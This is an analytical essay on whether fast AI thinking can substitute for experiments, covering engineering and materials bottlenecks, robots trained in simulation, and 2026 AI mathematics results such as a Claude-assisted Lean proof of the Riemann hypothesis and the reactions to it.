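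Engineers can also combine several tests in one. Suppose an engineer wants to know how each of seven changes to an engine affects its fuel use. Testing the unchanged engine and then each change alone takes eight runs. If the engineer instead makes several changes at once in a balanced pattern, all eight runs help measure every effect, and the typical error is half as large. Reaching that accuracy by repeating the one-at-a-time tests would take 32 runs. However, the method assumes that the changes don't interact. If two do, the engineer may mistake their joint effect for the effect of a third.

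Faster apparatus is another option. Global Times' *China achieves ‘AI-made’ quantum heterostructures* describes a robot that stacks sheets of material one atom thick, work that used to require a skilled person at a microscope. It made about 100 stacks in some 200 hours. The researchers also attempted 44 transfers with graphene sheets twisted by about 1.1 degrees, an angle at which graphene can superconduct. They measured 16 finished devices, and nine superconducted. But someone has to build the robot first, and then something else becomes scarce, such as the pure crystals for this work, which laboratories all over the world get from one institute in Japan.

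Finally, a designer can build something that works whichever hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Engineers actually gave a test satellite in 1977 a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground. They ran the clock without it for about 20 days, found that it gained about 38 microseconds a day, within 1% of Einstein's prediction, and switched the correction on. The design let them launch before they had the answer, but they still did the experiment. The approach also gets harder quickly as open questions are added, since a device that must cope with every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions has to work in 1,024 cases.

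### How much waiting limits the gain

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to an hour and 12 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour.

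In general, if thinking takes a share T of a project and experiments take a share E, then making thought s times faster and experiments k times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

1 / (T/s + E/k)

If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take the other 10%, speeding up only the thinking can't make the project more than ten times faster (1/0.1), even if thought is infinitely fast. The table shows how long a ten-year project of this kind would take.

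| Speed of thought | Experiments take as long as before | Experiments take a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 9.1 years |
| 10 times human | 1.9 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 times human | 1 year | 37 days |

Once thought is fast, making it faster adds little, and most of the remaining gains depend on the six substitutes. Yudkowsky and Soares give the Human Genome Project as a historical example of people working on such bottlenecks. It took 13 years instead of the planned 15, a modest speed-up overall, but better methods and equipment let the researchers map most of the genome in the last two years.

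The formula also assumes the project is fixed. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an AI safety FAQ answer, points out that a fast thinker could survey many possible technologies and pursue whichever needs the fewest experiments. This would lower E itself, provided one of those technologies achieves the goal.

A patient engineer could plan the same tests, so these gains fit the first reading, in which AI gets there sooner.

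### The Webb telescope

Yudkowsky and Soares offer space probes as evidence that people can get things right the first time when they have to. Software engineers release programs that don't quite work and then fix them, but nobody can easily repair a probe. The James Webb Space Telescope, which launched in December 2021, had to unfold on its way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. NASA's *Stress Tests* reports that the team had identified 295 places where a single failure could have spoiled the unfolding, but none of them failed.

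If each of the 295 had carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of getting through them all would have been only 5%. For a 95% chance, the average risk had to be about one in 5,750, even though the machine had never unfolded in space before.

However, the engineers had tested the telescope heavily on the ground. No chamber could reproduce its cold side and its warm side at once, so they tested it in two halves and used computer models to predict how the halves would behave together. One series of tests in a cold chamber lasted 100 days. For the models, the team had to measure the shrinkage of the supporting structure's materials in extreme cold more than 100 times as precisely as anyone had before.

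Tests also caught mistakes that no analysis of the design could have revealed. AmericaSpace's *Complexity, Human Errors & Other Factors Delay Webb Telescope Launch Again* (2018) reports that workers left some nuts on the sunshield's covers slightly loose so that the bolts would not snag the thin sheets. This stopped the nuts from locking, and after a test, engineers found loose hardware inside the spacecraft. Dealing with it took at least six months. Young (2018), who chaired an independent review of the project, told Congress that workers had also cleaned valves with the wrong solvent and connected test wiring wrongly. A superintelligence with a perfect design would still need to check the workmanship, unless it also had much more reliable workers.

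The engineers avoided relying on predictions where they could. Each of the mirror's 18 segments can move in steps of less than ten nanometres, so the team could correct errors of millimetres after launch using images of stars. They used feedback instead of a very accurate forecast, as with the broom balanced on a hand. All this care took money and time. The telescope cost about $9.7 billion and launched 14 years later than first planned.

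The next large telescope went more smoothly. NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope on 30 August 2026, ahead of schedule and on budget, and its solar panels and lower sunshade opened within an hour and a half. Its main camera has since recorded its first starlight (Kovac, 2026, *NASA’s Nancy Grace Roman Telescope glimpses its first cosmic light*).

### Why most chips need a second version

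The first version of a computer chip rarely works well enough to go into production, even though chips should be easier to get right than telescopes, since engineers can simulate a chip's digital logic exactly before anyone makes it. The *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by the chip-design software maker Siemens EDA and the Wilson Research Group, included 320 participants who worked on chips. Siemens EDA announced in September that only 5% of the chip respondents reported success with the first version, down from 14.4% in 2024.

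The figures had been higher before that, at 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. But the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so part of the earlier drop may come from asking different engineers. The fall since then is easier to trust, although Siemens EDA does not claim to know the cause. Many recent respondents work on processors and AI chips, which are especially complicated.

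These failures happen even though checking takes about half of a project's time. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) explains that even when every block of a chip passes its tests, the finished product can fail when the hardware, its software and its power supply interact. Sometimes the design depends on an assumption that nobody tested because nobody wrote it down.

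Exact simulation is also slow. A simulator running at 1,000 cycles a second needs more than 17 days to reproduce one second of a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. Engineers can therefore simulate only a tiny part of what the chip will do in use. Faster computers would help, and so would insight into which few seconds to simulate.

The 5% probably understates how often engineers could succeed if they had to. A second version of a chip costs far less than a second Webb telescope, so it may be sensible for a chip company to stop checking early and find the remaining faults by testing the first chips. An AI could therefore probably raise the rate a good deal by checking more, without any new ideas.

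AI can already design a chip quickly. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that started from a 219-word specification and designed several versions of a simple processor in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 GHz and performed about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from around 2011. The agent produced files ready for a factory, not a working chip, so the result doesn't show how often such a design would work the first time it is built.

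### Predicted crystals and real ones

For new materials, the main obstacle is the calculation. Physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in ordinary matter, the Schrödinger equation, for a century. But electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation must follow all of them together. On a grid with K points in each direction, describing N electrons takes

K<sup>3N</sup>

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons. With only ten points in each direction, that makes 10<sup>84</sup> numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

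Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, works with the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one's relation to all the others. Its simplest version often predicts a band gap that is half the true value or less. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. A more accurate method, GW, takes far longer and was still wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide in a 2006 comparison. The table assumes that the simplest version of density functional theory needs one minute for 100 electrons on a given supercomputer.

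| Electrons | Simple method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A much better approximation would be a clear example of insight, because no realistic amount of extra computing could achieve the same result. Nobody knows how accurate a fast approximation can be.

Machine learning has mostly made the existing approximations faster. ElementsClaw screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of computing on one graphics chip and listed 68,000 possible superconductors. Zhao reports that researchers have made and confirmed four. The best works only within 6.5 degrees of absolute zero, so none is of much practical use yet. SciTechDaily's *The Search for Room Temperature Superconductors Just Got a Huge AI Boost* describes two more that another team predicted with machine learning and then made. People found most of the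 more than 7,000 known superconductors by luck and had predicted only about 20, so these are real successes.

Most predicted materials have never been made. *Beyond Structure* (2026) refers to more than 50,000 hypothetical materials from large computer surveys, of which researchers had made only about 2%. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, note that several public databases now each list on the order of 100,000 compounds as stable, meaning that a calculation found no combination of other substances with lower energy. To test these predictions, they tried to make 34 compounds that the databases list as stable or nearly so, melting the elements together and examining the results with X-rays.

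Only four of the 34 compounds formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, and one of those was not the structure the databases favoured. In 11 cases, atoms that should have had separate places in the crystal were mixed together, or the researchers could not confirm the predicted order. Another 11 separated into several substances. Di Gianluca and colleagues used only one way of making the compounds, so another method might work for some of the failures.

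Temperature helps to explain the mixing. If two elements share the same places at random in equal numbers, the disorder lowers the material's free energy, which determines what forms, by

kT ln 2

for each atom that takes part, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt. The databases calculate energies at absolute zero, where the term vanishes, and they put most of the 34 compounds within 20 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom of their rivals. So an effect that the calculation leaves out can easily change the outcome.

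Earlier attempts had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe two of them. Gautier and colleagues stayed within a single family of compounds that chemists understand well, while Narayan and colleagues worked on compounds of sulfur and selenium. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which compounds a laboratory could make, then tested 16 in three days. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, ran for 17 days.

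| Attempt | Compounds made | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 15 of 16 | One well-understood family |
| Narayan and colleagues | 0 of 15 | |
| A-Lab | 36 of 57 | Includes partly disordered versions |
| Prein and colleagues | 7 of 16 | Six were already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 4 of 34 | Counts only new, ordered structures |

A-Lab's team first reported 41 new compounds. Other researchers re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. The team later corrected the count and explained that the compounds had been new only to its prediction system. The best result in the table supports the advice to choose a path that needs few experiments, because Gautier and colleagues worked where predictions were likely to be reliable. But someone who needs a material with a particular property can't always choose the chemistry.

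Language models have a similar difficulty. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven leading models from the summer of 2026 searched for insulating materials that could help cool stacked chips. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run by calculation, but the seven models together found only one material with a plausible way to make it.

A material that forms may still not work well enough to use. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), AI agents proposed materials for batteries and learned from the results. They still relied on trial and error, though they may have improved. One of their first 75 samples was both pure enough and conductive enough, compared with four of the last 75.

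### Robots trained in simulation

Robots are the strongest example Yudkowsky and Soares give of AI replacing tests with thought. Calculating the motion of solid objects takes much less computation than calculating the behaviour of electrons, and a robot with a camera can correct small errors as it goes.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, trained a humanoid robot for three long tasks that combine walking with handling objects. People guided a simulated robot through the tasks 45 times, and the system then generated 4,800 successful variations in simulation. With no training on a real robot, the controller completed the full tasks on real hardware 66.7% of the time, 20 percentage points more than one trained on real demonstrations under matched conditions. The team also raised success across five kinds of new conditions from 23% to 69% without collecting more real demonstrations.

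This is good evidence that simulation can replace a lot of physical practice, but the team still needed observations. They photographed the real rooms with a smartphone and filmed the objects up close. The simulated robot also made many failed attempts, which the system corrected or discarded. Simulation made trial and error safer and cheaper, though producing the examples this way was only 1.8 times as fast as collecting them on a real robot.

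Other results from 2026 vary widely. A robot arm in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials after training only in simulation, and twice recovered after missing its first grasp. But in *AffordSim* (2026), the best of five controllers had a success rate of only 25% on four tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug. A humanoid in *MATE* (2026) succeeded nine times out of ten in simulation and seven out of ten in reality, a difference that could be due to chance. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a gap, since all five of its controllers did better in simulation than on a real robot. The simulation still ranked them in the right order, so it was useful for choosing which controller to try first.

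*HuGo* (2026) attributes such losses mainly to errors in simulating contact and in how closely the robot follows its commands. The best AI-written controllers in that project still worked in 93.3% of real trials on one task and 66.7% on another. Those rates may be good enough for a robot that can pick up a dropped bottle and try again. A telescope with 295 steps, all of which must work, and a 93.3% chance of success at each would unfold correctly about once in 800 million launches.

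## What the mathematics of 2026 shows

Mathematics doesn't have the problems that hold back work on drugs, materials and robots, so it is the cleanest test of what thinking alone can achieve. A person and an AI working on the same conjecture can use the same axioms and published theorems. If the AI finds a proof that people haven't found, that must be because it thinks faster, knows more or has better ideas.

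Computers can also check the result. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. Programmers have written kernels in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean can't check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the one people care about, so someone still has to read that part.

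Readers can't tell from a checked proof how much search produced it. OpenAI gave an unusually good idea of the amount on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven. That rate is far too high for blind luck, although it doesn't account for whatever the model tried and rejected before it answered.

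### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a flat sheet that can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives nearly 2n pairs, since each point has four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points. A finer grid gives more. If the spacing is 1/5, each point has 12 neighbours at distance one, which are either five steps away along one axis or three steps along one and four along the other (because 3<sup>2</sup> + 4<sup>2</sup> = 5<sup>2</sup>). With a spacing of 1/√1105, it has 32. In 1946 Paul Erdős showed that the number of neighbours can grow without limit in this way, though more slowly than any fixed power of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

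In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. The model found arrangements of n points with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The advantage is tiny for any realistic number of points, since n<sup>0.014</sup> doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10<sup>71</sup>.

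Each point of a square grid corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model used larger number systems, which also contain solutions to more complicated equations and have many more numbers of length one. The theory that provides enough of these systems dates from the 1960s. Number theorists know it well, but few people who study arrangements of points would have expected to need it.

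The number theorist Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them through. The proof is also a good example of breadth, because its two halves come from fields whose experts rarely work together. Most people had believed Erdős and tried to prove him right, so nobody knows how long a determined search for a counterexample would have taken. Mathematicians could follow the proof once they had it. The result fits the first two readings, in which AI finds something sooner than a person would, or finds something that only a very large group of people would.

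### A counterexample in three lines

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches a small volume at each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed near every point. Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map. If so, such a map could never send two points to the same place.

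In July 2026 Claude found a counterexample. It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with coordinates

(1 + xy)<sup>3</sup>z + y<sup>2</sup>(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)<sup>2</sup>z + 3xy<sup>2</sup>(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x<sup>2</sup>y − x<sup>3</sup>z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which a patient student can confirm by hand. Yet the map sends (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0). The conjecture is therefore false for three variables. It is also false for any larger number, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The counterexample doesn't settle the case of two variables.

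Nobody needs an expert or Lean to accept this, which rules out the fourth reading, in which people could not even follow the answer. Finding the map is harder than checking it. Three polynomials of this size have up to 360 coefficients in total. If each coefficient can be any whole number from −12 to 12, there are about 10<sup>503</sup> maps to try. But this map has a symmetry: halving x, doubling y and quadrupling z quadruples the first coordinate, doubles the second and halves the third. Only 26 of the 360 coefficients can be nonzero in a map with this symmetry, which leaves about 2 × 10<sup>36</sup> maps. That is still too many to try one by one, but a mathematician might be able to solve for the 26 unknowns instead.

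So someone who thought of the symmetry would have saved more work than any computer could do. The formula doesn't show whether Claude started from the symmetry, noticed it later, or never noticed it. Either way, it is hard to argue that a person could never have found three short polynomials that use only undergraduate algebra. Mathematicians had published many faulty proofs of the conjecture over the decades, and they may simply have spent too little time on the possibility that it was false.

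### Unique games

A set of dials, each with ten positions, and a list of rules such as "dial 7 must be three places ahead of dial 2" form a unique game, because under each rule the position of one dial fixes the position of the other. If some setting of the dials satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each position of the first dial in turn and using the rules to set the others, until no rules conflict. But if even the best setting breaks one rule in a hundred, this method can make an early error that puts the rest of the dials in the wrong positions.

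In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that these near misses are as hard as satisfiability (the timetable problem). He proposed that, if each dial has enough positions, it is that hard to tell a list in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can, and that the same is true for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. To prove this, researchers would have to translate every timetable problem into dials, so that a possible timetable becomes a list with a nearly perfect setting and an impossible one becomes a list for which every setting is bad. By 2018, they had managed this with 50% in place of 99%.

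OpenAI's model proved the full conjecture in October 2026, and the company released a Lean version with the proof. A method from the 1990s can divide any network in two so that the number of links between the parts is at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless satisfiability can also be solved quickly.

According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that the proof invents a completely new construction. She had worked on the conjecture for years and knew what people had tried, so her opinion is better evidence of insight than outsiders' surprise. It supports the view that the model had an idea people lacked. It doesn't show whether people would eventually have found the idea themselves, and they had got halfway in 16 years.

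### What Riemann conjectured

About 25% of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann related this thinning out to the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, each point where the function is zero adds a kind of wave to the count of primes. If the point is b + ci, the wave's size at x is roughly x<sup>b</sup>. Riemann conjectured that b is always 1/2, which would mean that the usual estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by little more than √x. There are about 455 million primes below ten billion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 92,000.

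The October manuscripts included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that only requires b to stay below some fixed number less than one. In September, OpenAI had also solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite values. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a rival solution, compared that moment to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's defeat by the computer Deep Blue.

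On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions named after Peter Dirichlet.

### How the proof works

Alpöge and Claude started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero m times over, in the sense in which (x − 1)<sup>3</sup> is zero three times over at 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the number of solutions N satisfies

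N ≤ D / m

For a given D, a larger m gives a better bound. But mathematicians recognise repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

Whole numbers have a property that can play a similar role. A whole number that is divisible by 1,024 and smaller than 1,024 in size must be zero. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* uses this property to explain one of the proof's central ideas. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and these two constraints together limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

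The proof gets the divisibility by applying theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift takes the place of one repetition of a zero. A sum over the primes up to X requires a chain of about √X lifts, so the primes up to a million require about a thousand.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, gives the following argument. The lifts give an upper limit for certain sums over primes at every point of very long stretches, from Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup> (for example, from ten thousand to a million). If the zeta function had a zero with b greater than 1/2, its wave would break the limit somewhere in such a stretch, so there is no such zero. The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line b = 1/2, so there are none on the other side either. The last two steps use standard methods, and almost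 all the difficulty is in obtaining the limit.

### Who did what

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces much of Alpöge's own account. He says he had the two of them combining two different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and that he found the right setting in which to try the combination on the real one. After that, Claude took over. The detail he expects to astonish other mathematicians is the length of the chain, √X, which Claude suggested. His timeline runs from an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

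Alpöge also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his warning that his description of them "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, likened the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. That comparison credits Claude with the speed and Alpöge with the judgement. It doesn't match Alpöge's account, in which he largely chose the direction but Claude came up with some of the best ideas.

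Claude had already produced work in this area with less help. According to a note in Claude (2026), an August paper on the zeta function, one person posed the problem and guided the investigation, and the model produced the argument and verified it. Two mathematicians, including Alpöge, independently rederived the argument and took responsibility for communicating it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore came from cooperation, so it can't show what Claude would have done alone. But an expert with Claude got much further in six weeks than the world's number theorists had in 167 years. Those number theorists were at a disadvantage because they lacked the October results until then, but they also had them during the same six weeks.

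### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that the code runs without errors, and two separate programs confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics. Several kernels then accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

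The proof is correct, but its size made people wonder whether anyone would ever understand it. Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the figure was a joke and called the Lean code "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean. Volunteers tried to delete unused code automatically, but could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version never ran. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then rewrote the proof with Claude and published two new versions on 25 November. The table is based on someone reading one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, every day.

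| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 8 years |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 52 days |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 13 days |

A persistent person could read even the original proof within an ordinary career, so length alone doesn't put it beyond someone with unlimited time. Reading every line doesn't guarantee understanding, but the rewrites make it much less likely that the argument lacks a structure a person could grasp. Much of the original's length came from how Claude wrote the proof and from how much Mathlib lacked.

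Explanations for human readers have followed quickly. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several, including a 265-page account that Claude and two other AI systems wrote under the direction of Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, and a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it takes on trust. Rubinstein has also explained the main argument in 15 steps. But Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the 265-page account still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, and no independent mathematician had reviewed the whole argument by the end of November. In early December, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no journal had published a complete readable version. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution.

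The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede would not call the Lean code a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* they argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł makes a similar complaint in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, saying that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this result leaves that question unanswered. They have a point about what mathematicians want. But the hypothesis is true whatever one calls the code, and the code had been public for only two weeks, so the fact that nobody understood it yet is a weak reason to think that nobody can.

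### A human draft of 940 pages

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, released Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. If his proof were complete, it would show that one person could solve this problem in much less than unlimited time.

Reports about the draft seem to conflict. Brian Conrad of Stanford, Masullo's former supervisor, had spent months reading it and told reporters it was credible and had no major gaps. Masullo said it was not ready to circulate. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that page 522 still had a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. About eight hours after releasing the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to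 find problems in it. He took no position on whether the strategy could work.

McBurnett describes a later, closer check, a public project in which about 90 people and their AI agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Many of the false statements may be slips that are easy to repair, but that step is much more serious, because assuming it amounts to assuming the conclusion. Conrad may have been right that the rest of the argument is coherent, but as of early December 2026 Masullo has not proved the hypothesis.

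The draft therefore provides little evidence about the unlimited-time test. A new statement equivalent to a hard one is sometimes easier to prove, and Masullo had planned to spend another year on the manuscript. Twelve years is also far less than the thousands that the test allows.

### How new the ideas are

Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that researchers found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, which people had "toyed with" but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The Riemann proof, the year's other result about the zeta function, seemed to him at first glance to use "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it too early to say how much of that proof was new theory and how much was existing technique.

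Keating's remark about mental capacity matters most for the comparison with people. If the pieces of the quasi-Riemann proof were familiar and the difficulty was holding them all in mind, the model's advantage was breadth. Whether a person with unlimited time could match it then depends on whether written notes can replace working memory. For the Riemann proof, his impression suggests that the advantage was insight, but he gave it within days, before anyone had worked through the argument.

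In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that the problem would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So far, the proof looks more like a new connection. Stepanov's method, theta functions and elliptic curves are all decades old or older, and the novelty seems to lie in how the proof links them. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, and thinks any real difficulty in such a proof is a sign that mathematicians still have the wrong concepts.

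Whether a method works on other problems is a better test of insight than anyone's first impression. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, called Dedekind zeta functions. Axiom's proof relies on three published theorems whose proofs nobody has yet put into Lean, and someone still has to confirm that the code states the theorems correctly. If the extension is correct, the original proof contains a reusable idea.

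We can't tell from this whether people would eventually have found the idea. The proof uses much number theory that didn't exist in Riemann's time, so people could not have written it for most of the 167 years. Perhaps they needed only a few more decades. The result is a strong candidate for the third reading, in which people could follow the answer but would never find it, though everything known about it also fits the first reading.

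### Forecasts that failed

Almost nobody expected the proof in 2026. Tao suggested 2050 just 35 days before the announcement, saying that the problem needed something beyond current AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date was in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 a week before the proof appeared. Superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem (one of the seven on the Clay Institute's list) by the end of the year.

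Some of these misses are worse than others. The superforecasters may have been reasonable, since something with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. Claude's forecast is much harder to excuse. thezvi reports that, when asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. By contrast, Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt by betting at even odds in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026.

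The forecasters seem to have judged how hard the problem was for AI by how long people had failed to solve it. That was reasonable when AI had much the same strengths as people, but weaker. It works badly for a system that can draw on every branch of number theory, write millions of lines of code and follow an argument however ugly it is. Tao may have been right that a proof needed a new connection, and wrong only in thinking that AI could not yet make one. Anyone who now says that a problem needs a kind of creativity AI lacks has to explain why that problem differs from this one.

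Some people have since overreacted. In one prediction market, the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. (P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Solving one hard problem gives little evidence about how hard another one is.

### Fields without a checker

Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Understanding AI considers the opposite possibility, that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding.

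Both could be true, since Yudkowsky's claim is about things one can test. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and in mathematics a Lean kernel can supply one millions of times a day at almost no cost. No program can supply such a signal for a marriage proposal or a foreign policy, and a drug trial takes years to supply one. The attempt at quantum gravity fits this pattern, since no program could check whether its assumptions were the right ones.

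Parts of mathematics also have no checker. A proof assistant's kernel can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result matters. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that human judgement will matter most in deciding which questions and results are worth attention, because AI could produce hundreds of thousands of correct but fruitless variations on a theorem.

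Explaining a proof is another such task, and AI is noticeably worse at it than at finding proofs. McBurnett reports that Tao calls its record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. Alpöge decided that he could not publish anything readable. Explaining may be a separate skill that AI will learn more slowly, or developers may have put less effort into it because they have no easy way to score it. Rubinstein's and Adriazola's accounts suggest that AI can already draft useful explanations when a mathematician directs the work and notices what is missing.

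## Tests that would tell insight from speed

No experiment can give a person unlimited time, and even a very large one would fall far short of it. Suppose an AI solves a problem, its developer keeps the solution secret, and 1,000 mathematicians each spend a year on it without success. If they all had the same chance of success, we can be 95% confident that it was below about 0.3%. But someone with a 0.3% chance every year has a 95% chance of succeeding within 1,000 years. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a problem that nobody would ever solve from one that would take a single person a few centuries.

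Researchers have to use substitutes, such as hiding a known discovery from a machine or giving it no more experiments than a person gets.

### A machine that knows only what people knew in 1911

At a conference in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training a system on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915. According to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026), he expects a system to pass within a decade. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of test for other scientific breakthroughs, so the result would not depend on one theory.

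To run the test, researchers would train a model from scratch on text from before the cut-off, then prompt it for a better theory of gravity. They could check its answer against numbers that are now well established, such as the 43 arcseconds per century of Mercury's precession that Newton's theory doesn't explain. They could also give the model the result of any experiment it proposed, as long as someone could have run it at the time.

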